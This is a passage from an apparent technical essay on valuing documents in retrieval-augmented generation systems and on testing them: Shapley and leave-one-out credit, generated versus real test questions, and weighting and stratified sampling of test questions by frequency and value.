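This fails when documents overlap. Suppose documents A and B are identical, and either one is enough to answer the only test question. V is 1 if the knowledge base contains A, B or both, and 0 if it contains neither. Removing only A leaves V at 1, so A's leave-one-out value is 0, and so is B's. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) points out that someone who removes both documents because each looks worthless loses the whole value.

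The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids this. It imagines adding the documents one at a time and averages the increase from adding d over every possible order. With n documents,

φ(d) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S ∪ {d}) − V(S)],

summed over every set S of the other documents, where |S| is the number of documents in S. If A comes first, it adds 1 and B adds 0. If B comes first, the amounts are reversed. Each document therefore gets one half, and the two values add up to the total score.

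Duplicates have a similar effect in real documents. Yuan and colleagues covered up the passage listed as the source of an answer, then every other copy of the fact. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not the second. In a leave-one-out test, those passages would have seemed unnecessary, even though the answers depended on the fact they contained. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, and the questions were chosen because copies existed.

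The two methods also differ when documents conflict. In the toy company, the 2023 travel policy contains the flight instructions, but the reader fetches it instead of the 2025 notice and so misses the new hotel limit.

| Document | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 travel policy | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2025 notice | 0 | 0.2 |
| Laptop guide | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **0.1** | **0.5** |

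Leave-one-out correctly predicts that deleting the policy raises the score by 0.1. The policy's Shapley value is positive because the policy would add 0.3 to a collection without the notice. A curator deciding whether to delete one page should therefore use leave-one-out, and measure again after each deletion. The Shapley value is better for finding pages that could contribute more than they do now, such as the notice, which contributes nothing only because the search never returns it.

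Shapley values would make a poor reward for a curator, however. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that a participant can increase its total share by copying itself. If the curator wrote document A and saves a second copy, the three identical documents get one third each, and the curator's share rises from one half to two thirds. The *Banzhaf value*, which gives every set S equal weight, removes this incentive, but Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total score. Under it, A gets one half before the copying, and A and its copy get one quarter each afterwards.

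### The cost of credit

An exact Shapley calculation for n documents requires an answer for every combination of them, or 2ⁿ − 1 answers per question. That is 255 for eight documents and more than a million for 20. Researchers therefore usually divide credit only among the passages retrieved for a question, and even then they approximate the values.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan group documents with similar meanings, calculate a value for each group, and divide it evenly among the group's documents. On 48 queries about Amazon products, this method reached a given accuracy with far fewer evaluations than standard sampling methods. Dividing the value equally among all the reviews produced an average error of more than 150%. But grouping by similarity looks risky for a company wiki, because an outdated policy and its replacement can differ by only one number, and they would get the same value.

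*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) saves more by not generating new answers. A language model splits the existing answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. Each point's overall support is the score of its best source, which makes the exact Shapley values easy to calculate. If two sources support a point at 0.9 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better source gets the remaining 0.3, for totals of 0.6 and 0.3. The method largely agreed with human labels of the relevant sources and used less than 6% of the tokens of the full calculation. But it credits sources for supporting the answer that the system produced, so a document that supports a wrong answer can also earn credit.

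Overlap is also a problem for other shortcuts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) warns that one approximation treats documents as independent, which is unrealistic for documents retrieved to answer the same question.

Leave-one-out is often practical for a curator. Removing a document affects only the questions that retrieved it, so if a simple search returns five passages for each of 200 questions, the test needs at most 1,000 new answers, even if the wiki has many thousands of pages. The search has to run again for each new answer, because another passage may replace the missing one. An agent that searches several times per question would need more runs.

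### How WriteBack-RAG assigns credit

Lu and colleagues used closed-book scores to decide which documents deserved rewriting. WriteBack-RAG, their method for adding condensed entries to a collection, passes each training question through two gates. The *utility gate* keeps a question if

s_RAG − s_closed > 0.01 and s_RAG > 0.1,

where s_closed and s_RAG are the model's scores without and with retrieved documents. This excludes questions that the model can already answer and those that it still fails with the documents.

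The *document gate* then gives the model one retrieved document at a time. A document passes if the score with that document alone exceeds the closed-book score by more than 0.01. If none passes, the method keeps the top two search results. The model that condenses the selected documents is not given the official answer.

Testing each document alone avoids the zero that leave-one-out gives to duplicates, since both copies would pass. But it misses documents that help only in combination. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, no document passed on its own for 96% of the selected questions. On Natural Questions, raising the document threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the final score from 34.8% to 33.9%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the higher threshold discarded documents that were weak alone but useful together.

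The method's gain averaged 2.14 points across the six question sets, but ranged from 4.8 on fact checking to 0.6 on zsRE, which asks for specific facts about people and things. On Natural Questions, Gemma scored 30.6% from memory, 31.4% with plain retrieval from Wikipedia and 34.8% with the new entries. The original articles therefore added 0.8 points to the score from memory, and the new entries, written from documents already in the collection, added another 3.4.

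Lu and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the documents by swapping entries between two RAG methods. One puts all the passages into a single prompt, and the other, RePlug, has the model read them separately and combines its predictions. Each method gained 2.4 to 3.8 points with entries made using the other, and 2.3 to 3.4 points with its own. They conclude that the improvement is in the collection itself.

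This is encouraging, but the two methods are very similar. With Gemma, their original scores differed by less than 0.1 points on five of the six question sets. The experiment also didn't test whether entries made with one language model help another, which a company needs to know before an upgrade.

### What happens when the reader changes

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared four language models directly. They define the value of a passage d for a model L and a question q as

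u(d; L, q) = Acc(L with d) − Acc(L without d),

where Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A passage is useful to a model if this difference is positive. Each model did best with the passages that had been useful to it, and worse with those selected for the other models. This is partly true by construction, because a passage qualified only if it had already led that model to the right answer on that question. More informative is that passages chosen by people were often second best for every model. Much of a passage's value therefore seems to be common to different readers.

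The value of a knowledge base probably depends on the model reading it, but the effects of some edits vary much more between readers than others. Adding a private fact should help any model that can find it, because no model could have known it already. Rewording a title for one search system may do nothing for another. In the toy example, deleting the old travel policy helped the original reader and hurt the stronger one. Correcting the hotel figure was safer because it helped the original reader and left the stronger one's score unchanged.

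After an upgrade, the company should test the old documents with the new model as well. Suppose it gets these scores:

| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old documents | 50% | 64% |
| Cleaned-up documents | 58% | 67% |

The clean-up raised the score by 8 points with the old model but raises it by only 3 with the new one. If the company wants to divide the 17-point rise between the two changes, Shapley values give the clean-up 5.5 points (the average of 8 and 3) and the upgrade 11.5. The 3-point gain is more relevant to deciding what to edit next, because staff now use the new model. The gain may be smaller because the new model can answer more questions without the wiki, or can make better use of a messy one, so it doesn't mean that the documents got worse.

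A larger version of this table would show how far the value of documents carries over from one reader to another. Researchers could have the same curator edit separate copies of one company's wiki, using a different reader to score the edits to each copy. They would then test the original and every copy with all of those readers and with several not used in the editing, including models released later and different search systems. They would give every reader the same held-out real queries and report separate results for the questions that none of the readers could answer closed-book.

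If the copies' scores rose about as much with unfamiliar readers as with the one used for editing, the improvement would be in the documents. If the gains mostly disappeared, the curator would have adapted the wiki to one reader. Stronger readers might gain less from every copy, but the copies might still score in the same order. A company could then choose between versions of its documents without knowing which model it will use next year.

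## Do generated questions predict results on real ones?

A company with no query logs may have to judge its documents by generated questions and hope that real ones would lead to the same conclusions. There is good evidence against expecting an assistant that scores 85% on generated questions to answer about 85% of real ones. The evidence is mixed on whether generated questions can still put competing systems, or competing versions of the documents, in the right order. There is very little evidence on whether they can point a curator to the documents that most need work.

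### A student chatbot in Warsaw

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested the search component of a chatbot for mathematics and computing students at Warsaw University of Technology. They used the default interface of Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. The chatbot had not launched and had no logs, so they also asked students what they had recently needed to know and collected 322 questions from 89 people.

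The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. Gemini Notebook generated full sentences about the conditions for registering for a semester, while students wrote questions like "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?".

Two people who had helped assemble the documents matched the students' questions to the pages that answered them. They could not name a page for 157 of the 322 questions (49%), because the question required live data or personal details, or was too vague. Only 53 pages answered the rest, and the academic calendar answered a quarter of those questions. The generated questions drew on 165 pages, and no page accounted for more than 5.5% of those questions.

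Kucia and Gawlik measured *Hit@5*, the share of questions for which the right page is among the first five search results. ChromaDB and Qdrant are databases for storing and searching passages.

| Search method | Generated questions | Student questions | Seconds per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChromaDB, by meaning | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, by meaning | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, by meaning and keywords | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

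Hit@5 fell by 29 to 37 points on the students' questions, excluding the 157 that had no page. Counting those as misses would lower the best score to 0.28. The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the fall. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, and the combined search never scored below 0.824.

The generated questions also favoured the slowest method, which combines keyword search with search by meaning. A long question written from a page tends to repeat the page's words, so keyword search has plenty to match. In Qdrant, adding keywords found the right page for about 87 more generated questions. A question like "Timetable?" has only one word to match. On the students' questions, the combined search found three fewer pages than search by meaning alone and took 1.7 times as long.

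Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but a difference of three questions out of 165 could easily be chance. Keywords showed no benefit on the students' questions, though there may be too few questions to rule out a small one.

A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also score 0.545 on the students' questions. The Hit@5 of a fixed list is the share of questions that its pages answer, and here five pages answered 90 of the 165. The same method scores only 0.233 on the generated questions, which are spread more evenly across pages. The real search is still useful because it can find the other 48 pages and doesn't require knowing in advance which pages are popular. But it's hard to judge the quality of a search from a Hit@5 of 0.545 without this baseline.

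The study covers only one faculty, and people may write shorter questions in a survey than they would type into a chatbot. But other comparisons, including the earlier one on Wix's help centre, also find that generated questions are easier. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 real queries with 31 generated ones, using search systems that research teams had entered in a 2023 evaluation. The systems tended to score higher on the generated queries.

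### Comparing two rankings

An inflated score does no harm to a comparison if every system gains about the same amount. To check whether two sets of questions rank systems alike, researchers often use *Kendall's τ* (tau). It takes every pair of systems and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order and D is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

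In a small example from the Wix data, Cohen and colleagues ran four language models with the same search method and had a judge model score the answers for factual accuracy.

| Model | Real questions | Generated questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The four models form six pairs. GPT-4o ranks above the other three models on both real and generated questions, and GPT-4o mini ranks above Gemini on both, so the two rankings agree on four pairs. They disagree on the other two because Claude beats GPT-4o mini and Gemini on real questions but loses to both on generated ones. Kendall's τ is therefore (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

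A low τ doesn't always lead to a bad decision. A company choosing one of these models would pick GPT-4o whether it used the generated questions or the real ones. However, GPT-4o also wrote the generated questions and graded all the answers, which may have helped it.

Two systems can also rank in the same order on real and generated questions, but with a different gap between them. Search by meaning beat keyword search on both Wix sets, but its lead in retrieving the needed information was about 8 points on real questions and 2 on generated ones. A company that tested only on the generated questions might have wrongly decided that the better search wasn't worth paying for.

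### Search settings and language models

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared rankings on four datasets. Two were public sets of questions about Wikipedia, SQuAD and ASQA. The other two came from assistants at the software company Pega, one for a product's documentation and one for sales material, and contained real queries with answers that people had checked or edited. Each dataset had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 from a sample of the documents.

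The first experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the search. In three settings, the system returned at most one, five or ten passages that were similar enough to the question. In the fourth, it returned the top ten regardless of similarity. The four settings ranked mostly the same on human and generated questions. Averaged over the datasets, τ was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, and 0.67 when they were scored on similarity in meaning.

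Agreement fell to almost zero (τ = 0.08) on a measure of how high the search ranked the relevant passages. The top passage was usually enough for generated questions, but the setting that returned only one passage did clearly worse on most of the human sets.

The second experiment kept the search the same and compared five language models, or four on the sales data. The rankings from generated and real questions often disagreed, and on some datasets and measures τ was negative. van Elburg and colleagues suggest that generated questions are simpler and more specific, which leaves less room for different good answers. Differences in style between language models may also affect their scores more on open-ended questions. The search experiment avoided this problem because the same model wrote all the answers. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions and reference answers that it wrote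 itself, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use a reference answer.

Rahmani and colleagues similarly found that systems built on GPT-4 tended to do better when GPT-4 had written the queries or judged the results. The overall rankings still agreed moderately to strongly with those from human queries and judgments.

The good result for search settings is weaker evidence than it looks. The four settings differed mainly in how much text they gave the model, and more text generally helped on both kinds of question. With only four systems, two unrelated rankings would also reach a τ of 0.67 or more about 17% of the time. In Warsaw, where the methods differed in how they used a question's wording, generated questions predicted results on real ones poorly. Generated questions may therefore be more reliable for choosing how many passages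 to return than for choosing between searching by keyword and searching by meaning. That would be a problem for a curator, because retitling a page in users' own words raises the test score only if the test questions use those words too.

### Making generated questions more realistic

If wording is the problem, a better generator might solve it. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) looked at one way to tell generated queries from human ones. They gave eight language models short stories about people who needed information, and compared the models' queries with those of crowd workers who read the same stories. In one story, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A typical person might search for its symptoms in humans, but one model's query mentioned prion disease and Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms that a worried friend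 would probably learn only from the search results.

With an ordinary prompt, about a third of the queries contained a term that was prominent in the relevant documents but that no crowd worker had used. Telling the models to avoid such terms lowered the share to about a fifth, and filtering the queries afterwards removed nearly all of these terms. Human annotators thought that just under half of the flagged terms required research, so the true share is probably lower. Newer models are not necessarily better, since GPT-5.4 used flagged terms in 37% of its queries and GPT-4.1 in 28%.

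Removing these terms probably wouldn't fix the scores, because they explained less than 2% of the variation. When Ma and colleagues ranked three search methods on each topic, the average τ between human and generated queries was only 0.49 with the most careful prompt, and 0.31 when the prompt told the model to write as an expert. In this study, the generated queries scored lower than the human ones on the standard measure. They often retrieved documents that nobody had judged for relevance, which the measure counts as irrelevant.

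Showing the generator examples of real queries seems to work better. Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, in *Generative Benchmarking*, did this for the documentation assistant of Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. They first removed documents that users were unlikely to ask about, such as funding announcements. They then tested four embedding models on generated and real queries, and measured how often the right document was among the first ten results. The best model scored 0.68 on generated queries and 0.67 on real ones, and the weakest scored 0.53 and 0.44. The four models ranked in the same order on both sets, but two of them swapped places between the sets on a measure that also takes into account the document's position in the results.

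The models ranked similarly on queries generated without examples but scored higher, so the examples mainly helped predict the absolute scores. Hong and colleagues left out real queries with no matching document, which were 133 of the 693 they checked by hand. The comparison also covers only one company, and most of the team works for Chroma, which sells a search database.

Giving the model real queries as examples was not enough in a Danish study, *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026). Hussain and Nielbo took 1,000 queries from the logs of Denmark's national encyclopedia and had GPT-5.2 generate 1,000 more from the encyclopedia's articles, using real queries as a guide to style. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote the generated queries twice, once as keywords and once as natural questions.

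They used these queries to compare two ways of searching. HyDE has a language model write an imaginary answer to each query and then searches for passages that resemble it. A cascade starts with an ordinary search and uses a language model only if that search finds nothing. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a query for which the search found nothing scored 1.

| Queries | Average words | Cascade | HyDE every time |
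| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real, from logs | 7.0 | 4.08 | 3.94 |
| Generated, original wording | 21.5 | 4.56 | 4.61 |
| Generated, as keywords | 6.5 | 4.47 | 4.61 |
| Generated, as natural questions | 14.4 | 4.62 | 4.61 |

The cascade did better on real queries and was also about a third faster. The keyword versions gave the most misleading result, although their average length was almost the same as that of real queries. HyDE found sources for 32.9 percentage points more of the keyword queries than ordinary search did, but for only 14.2 points more of the real ones. Despite the similar average length, 27% of real queries had three words or fewer, compared with 11% of the keyword versions. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the gap in results mainly to vocabulary that overlaps less with the articles.

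Two other studies are more encouraging. In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026), generated "tip of the tongue" queries, which describe something whose name the searcher has forgotten, gave results comparable to those of the original queries with several kinds of search. The one exception was the number of relevant documents that a search by meaning found in its first 1,000 results. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) reports that giving the generator examples of human queries made its searches for scientific papers about as realistic as human-written ones in a blind comparison. But this kind of realism doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, since a person might well have taken the Danish keyword queries for real ones.

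### Finding the documents that need work

None of these studies tested whether generated questions lead a curator to the right documents, but the Warsaw data show how such questions could mislead one. Questions about class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. For thesis procedures, the shares were 1.2% and 6.3%.

Suppose a curator can either rewrite the thesis pages, which would raise the success rate on thesis questions by 50 points, or improve the schedule pages, which would raise the success rate on schedule questions by 20 points.

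| Edit | Gain on generated questions | Gain on student questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite the thesis pages | 3.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Improve the schedule pages | 1.7 points | 5.4 points |

Ranking by the generated questions put the thesis pages first, although the schedule pages would help students nine times as much. If the company knew the real demand for each topic, it could correct this mistake by weighting the topics to match. Weighting would not help with the academic calendar category, which accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions but had no generated questions.

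The 157 student questions without a page are harder still. Some may require a new document, but a question about today's timetable might need a link to the live timetable instead. Even for class schedules, the most popular topic, the annotators could match only 47% of questions to a single page.

### Testing versions of a knowledge base

The Warsaw study and the van Elburg study both changed the search or the language model and kept the documents the same. A curator changes the documents and keeps the search and the model the same, so neither study directly shows whether generated questions can rank versions of a knowledge base. The language models van Elburg and colleagues compared are also several generations old, and current ones might differ less in style.

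A direct test would start with one organisation's documents and several months of dated queries. Human editors and AI agents would produce about 20 versions of the documents by correcting facts, retitling, merging and deleting pages, and adding new ones. Some versions should contain deliberate damage, so that the researchers know in advance that those versions are worse. Neither the human editors nor the agents would see the test questions.

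The same reader would then answer four sets of questions with every version:

- questions generated once from the original documents
- questions generated afresh from each version
- questions generated with examples of earlier real queries
- real queries from after the editing, including those that the original documents could not answer

Experts would write the answers to the real queries without looking at the edited versions. The researchers would calculate τ between the ranking from the real queries and each of the other three. With 20 versions, two unrelated rankings would give a τ between about −0.32 and 0.32 in 95% of cases, so a τ of 0.6 would be convincing, which it can't be with only four systems.

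The real queries are only a sample, so they would not rank the versions perfectly either. The researchers should split them at random into two halves and calculate τ between the rankings the halves produce. If that τ is only 0.7, a τ of 0.65 between the generated questions and the real queries is about as high as anyone could expect.

They should also report how many points the company would lose on real queries by choosing the version that scored best on generated ones. That loss matters more than τ when the best versions are nearly tied. Separate results for each kind of edit would also be useful, because generated questions might rank factual corrections well but new pages badly. A company could then use generated questions to judge corrections and save its scarce real queries for new pages.

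## How much should each question count?

A curator in Warsaw who weighted questions by student demand would improve the schedule pages before the thesis pages. But demand is only one way to set the weights w(q) in the downstream score, and it gives a question about a forgotten password the same weight as an equally common question about a data breach.

A helpdesk assistant might receive 1,000 questions a month on four topics. A correct answer is worth what the company saves compared with giving a wrong answer or none.

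| Topic | Questions a month | Value of a correct answer | Share of traffic | Share of total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passwords | 500 | $5 | 50% | 2.1% |
| Expenses | 300 | $10 | 30% | 2.6% |
| Leave | 195 | $60 | 19.5% | 10.0% |
| Reporting a data breach | 5 | $20,000 | 0.5% | 85.3% |

Suppose the assistant correctly answers 70% of questions about passwords, 60% about expenses, 50% about leave and 80% about breaches. The curator has time to rewrite one guide, and a rewrite would raise the share of correct answers on its topic to 90%. The table shows how many points each rewrite would add to the total score.

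| Guide | Equal weight per topic | Weight by frequency | Weight by frequency × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passwords | 5.0 | **10.0** | 0.4 |
| Expenses | 7.5 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Leave | **10.0** | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Data breach | 2.5 | 0.05 | **8.5** |

Each weighting puts a different guide first. The company could also set a minimum standard, such as 90% on breach questions, however rare they are. The curator would then start with the breach guide and use the company's weights for the other questions to choose the next one.

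### The case for each weighting

In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) argue for looking at each topic separately. They point out that a company often doesn't know what its users will ask, and an average over test queries then mostly reflects how someone put the test together. They divided a public collection of medical documents into 326 topics and found that 26 of them contained 17.3% of the documents but had only 1.1% of the test queries. They also compared two embedding models on 1,000 resampled test sets. OpenAI's model won 32% of the time when every query counted equally and 63% when every topic did.

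If every topic gets equal weight, the result depends on how the topics are divided. If the helpdesk splits leave into annual, sick and parental leave, the weight on leave rises from a quarter to a half, even though staff ask the same questions. NHS England weighted its patient survey questions equally because it had no robust evidence for separate weights. *The problem with composite indicators*, an article about hospital ratings, argues that NHS England had no evidence for equal weights either.

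The Consortium for Service Innovation, an industry group, favours weighting questions by how often they are asked. It promotes a method called KCS, in which support staff write and correct articles while they solve cases. The Consortium's *Demand Driven* argues that people are bad at predicting what others will need, so demand should determine which articles to write and improve. Frequency weights also make the score easy to interpret, because it is the share of questions asked that the assistant gets right.

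Weighting questions by frequency and value makes sense if the company wants to reduce its total losses and trusts its estimates, but it can lead to extreme priorities. Raising the success rate on breach questions by one point is worth $1,000 a month, more than the $900 from rewriting the expenses guide.

Minimum standards are common in tests of medical AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions, caps a conclusion's score at 1 out of 3 if it rests on a critical factual error, so that good reasoning or formatting can't make up for the error. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately from the average for the same reason. A helpdesk could reject any version of its documents that scores below 90% on breach questions, without estimating the cost of a breach. It would still have to decide which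 topics are critical, and every department will probably suggest some.

### Estimating frequency

Counting questions by topic requires grouping them first. For their study of student questions, Kucia and Gawlik had annotators label each question by what the student was trying to do, then reconcile the labels into one set of categories. They fixed the categories before applying them to the generated questions, so the categories followed students' needs rather than the layout of the website.

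Support teams can collect counts as they work. The Consortium's *Technique 1.3* recommends linking each case to the article that resolved it. Cases that nobody resolved have no article to link to, so the company has to count them separately.

One month of logs is too little to estimate how often a rare topic comes up. Five breach questions in a month are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 a month. If the true average were below 2.3, the leave guide would rank above the breach guide in the last column of the table. With 60 questions over a year, the range narrows to between 3.8 and 6.4 a month, so the breach guide stays first.

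### Estimating value

The simplest estimates come from handling time. If a helpdesk worker costs $60 an hour, a password question that takes five minutes costs $5, and an expense question that takes ten costs $10. A failed leave question might go to the HR department, which spends half an hour on it, at a cost of $30. If one employee in 20 acts on a wrong answer, and each such mistake costs $600 to fix, that adds an average of $30 per question.

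The breach figure is much less certain. It could come from assuming that one failed answer in 100 delays a report long enough to cause a $2 million loss. No company has enough breaches to check that assumption. The breach guide comes first as long as the value is above $9,360, so it would still come first if the true value were half the estimate. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the value is $2,000, and the curator should start with the leave guide.

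Experts can grade the harm instead, and written criteria seem to make the grades much more consistent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had language models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them. The two tests used different pairs of models and different sets of details, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference. Two clinicians then applied the criteria to 32 findings between them. They matched the existing grade in 25 cases and were one grade off in the other seven.

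In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had specialists rate the benefit and harm of 4,249 actions a doctor might take in 100 real cases. On clearly right or wrong actions, the specialists' ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. When AI systems advised on these cases, more than 80% of their severe errors were omissions. An estimate of value should therefore include the harm from missing advice as well as from wrong advice.

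This kind of agreement shows that experts can grade harm consistently, but not that they could put a dollar figure on a breach. Experts who agree can also all be wrong about how often a late report leads to a large loss.

### How a hospital score changed its weights

US hospitals provide a well-documented case of moving from frequency to frequency × value. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal agency, publishes a safety score called PSI 90 that combines the rates of about ten complications and affects what Medicare pays hospitals. At first the weights reflected only how common each complication was. Zrelak, Utter and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating harms into the weighting*, objected that hip fractures after surgery had 0.18% of the weight, although a fracture causes more suffering than some of the common complications. They replaced the old weights with

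weight(c) = N(c) × H(c) / Σ N(j) × H(j),

where the sum runs over all the complications j, N is the number of cases, and H is the average harm per case. To find H, they used Medicare records to estimate how much a complication raises the chance of each bad outcome, such as death or a long stay in a nursing facility. They multiplied each increase by the severity of the outcome, on a scale where death is 1, and added up the results. Published severity figures covered only some outcomes, so 11 clinicians ranked them all, and a curve fitted to the published figures turned the other ranks into numbers.

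The table compares the two kinds of weight for some of the complications, using the same definitions and case counts for both.

| Complication | Cases | Harm per case | Weight by frequency | Weight by frequency × harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haemorrhage or haematoma | 22,792 | 0.057 | 25.7% | 8.5% |
| Respiratory failure | 20,918 | 0.222 | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Sepsis | 10,600 | 0.310 | 12.0% | 21.6% |
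| Kidney injury | 1,742 | 0.358 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Hip fracture | 1,067 | 0.144 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The weight of haemorrhage fell by two thirds, and that of sepsis nearly doubled. But hip fractures, the original example of a neglected complication, received slightly less weight because the measured harm per fracture was below average. Their share exceeds the old 0.18% only because AHRQ had also changed which complications the score includes and how it defines them. A company should therefore estimate the harm before assuming that a rare question deserves more weight.

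Zrelak and colleagues tested the new weights by randomly changing every severity figure by up to 15%, and more than 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. They acknowledge that 11 clinicians, recruited for convenience, are a small group. A 15% change is also small compared with the possible tenfold error in the breach estimate.

The same caution applies to other findings that weights hardly matter. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) combines eight measures of answer quality, using weights that reflect an organisation's tolerance for risk, and finds that other weights typically shift the scores by less than 3%. But its weights differ by at most a factor of two, from 0.10 to 0.20, while an answer about a breach is worth 4,000 times as much as one about a password.

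AHRQ still multiplies frequency by harm. In its 2025 specification of PSI 90, the weight for pressure ulcers is 21.9%, up from 6.0% in the version that Zrelak and colleagues describe. The harm estimate did not change, but pressure ulcers rose from 3.3% to 14.3% of the cases. A helpdesk should likewise update its counts even if it keeps its estimates of value.

### When the test has a different mix from the traffic

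Suppose the company's test set has 50 questions on each topic. A plain average of the results is 65%, but it counts breach questions 50 times as heavily as their share of traffic. *Importance weighting* corrects this by giving each test question the weight

r = p / q,

where p is the share that its topic should have and q is the topic's share of the test set. To match traffic, each password question gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and each breach question gets 0.005 / 0.25 = 0.02. The corrected score is the sum of r × u over the test questions, divided by the sum of r, where u is the score for each answer. For weights based on value, p is the topic's share of total value.

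Klearman and colleagues give the error without the correction as the sum over topics of (q − p) × μ, where μ is the success rate on the topic. Here the error is 1.85 points. The correction can't help with a topic that has no test questions, like the academic calendar in Warsaw, or with generated questions that use the wrong words.

Reweighting has a cost in precision, because a few heavily weighted questions can decide the result. A common way to measure this is the *effective sample size*,

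n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each test question. This is roughly the number of equally weighted questions that would give the same precision.

| Weights | Score | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 65.0% | 200 |
| Frequency | 63.2% | 132 |
| Frequency × value | 76.3% | 68 |

Under the value weights, the 200 questions are statistically equivalent to about 68 equally weighted ones, because the 50 breach questions carry 85% of the weight. One breach question moves the score by 1.7 points, while a password question moves it by 0.04.

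A random sample of traffic would be far worse for this purpose. A sample of 200 questions would contain one breach question on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. If the questions were weighted by value, the sample's effective size would typically be between one and two. Wu and colleagues similarly note that reviewing a sample of medical advice cases can't reliably find rare but severe failures.

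### Stratified sampling

The remedy is to divide the questions into groups, or *strata*, and choose how many to test from each. The company then combines the groups' success rates using the weights it wants. For a test of n questions, the most precise choice for group k is

n_k = n × W_k σ_k / Σ W_j σ_j,

where W is the group's weight and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. For answers that are simply right or wrong, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)), which is largest when the success rate μ is 50%. A topic therefore deserves more test questions if it matters more or if its results are less predictable. When nobody knows σ in advance, a small pilot can estimate it. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, starts with 5% of the questions in each group.

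With value weights, the formula assigns 165 of the helpdesk's 200 test questions to breaches, 24 to leave, 6 to expenses and 5 to passwords. This cuts the margin of error on the total from 9.6 points either way, with 50 questions per topic, to 5.7. But five questions are too few for the curator to judge the password guide. Testing 20 questions on each of the three common topics and 140 on breaches gives a margin of 6.1, so the curator can still assess the other topics with little loss of precision on the total.

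Those 140 breach questions would take more than two years to collect at five a month, so security staff would have to write realistic scenarios to make up the number. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) notes the same difficulty, that the formula can require more items than a group contains. A company that wants a strict minimum standard needs many breach questions anyway, because even a perfect score on 50 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

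Strata can also be based on popularity. *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines* (2014) describes a study that sorted a German search log by popularity and divided it into ten segments with equal traffic. Taking queries from each segment ensures that the sample includes both common and rare ones. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), Wang, Whitworth and colleagues grouped queries by both topic and popularity. With 2,000 queries, this cut the standard deviation of their relevance measure by 52% compared with simple random sampling. They also used larger samples, which labelling by a language model made practical. Together, the two changes reduced the smallest change they could detect from between 1.3% and 1.5% to at most 0.25%.

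### Disputes over the weights

Critics say frequency weights neglect small groups and rare emergencies. If ten people in a company of 2,000 use screen readers, their questions about accessible software will never be a large share of the traffic. Estimates based on handling time won't help them either, because their questions take no longer to handle than anyone else's. The Consortium would reply that most predicted needs never arise, and that time spent on them is taken away from questions people do ask. Its *Technique 2.1* advises against spending any time or money reviewing articles that nobody refers to.

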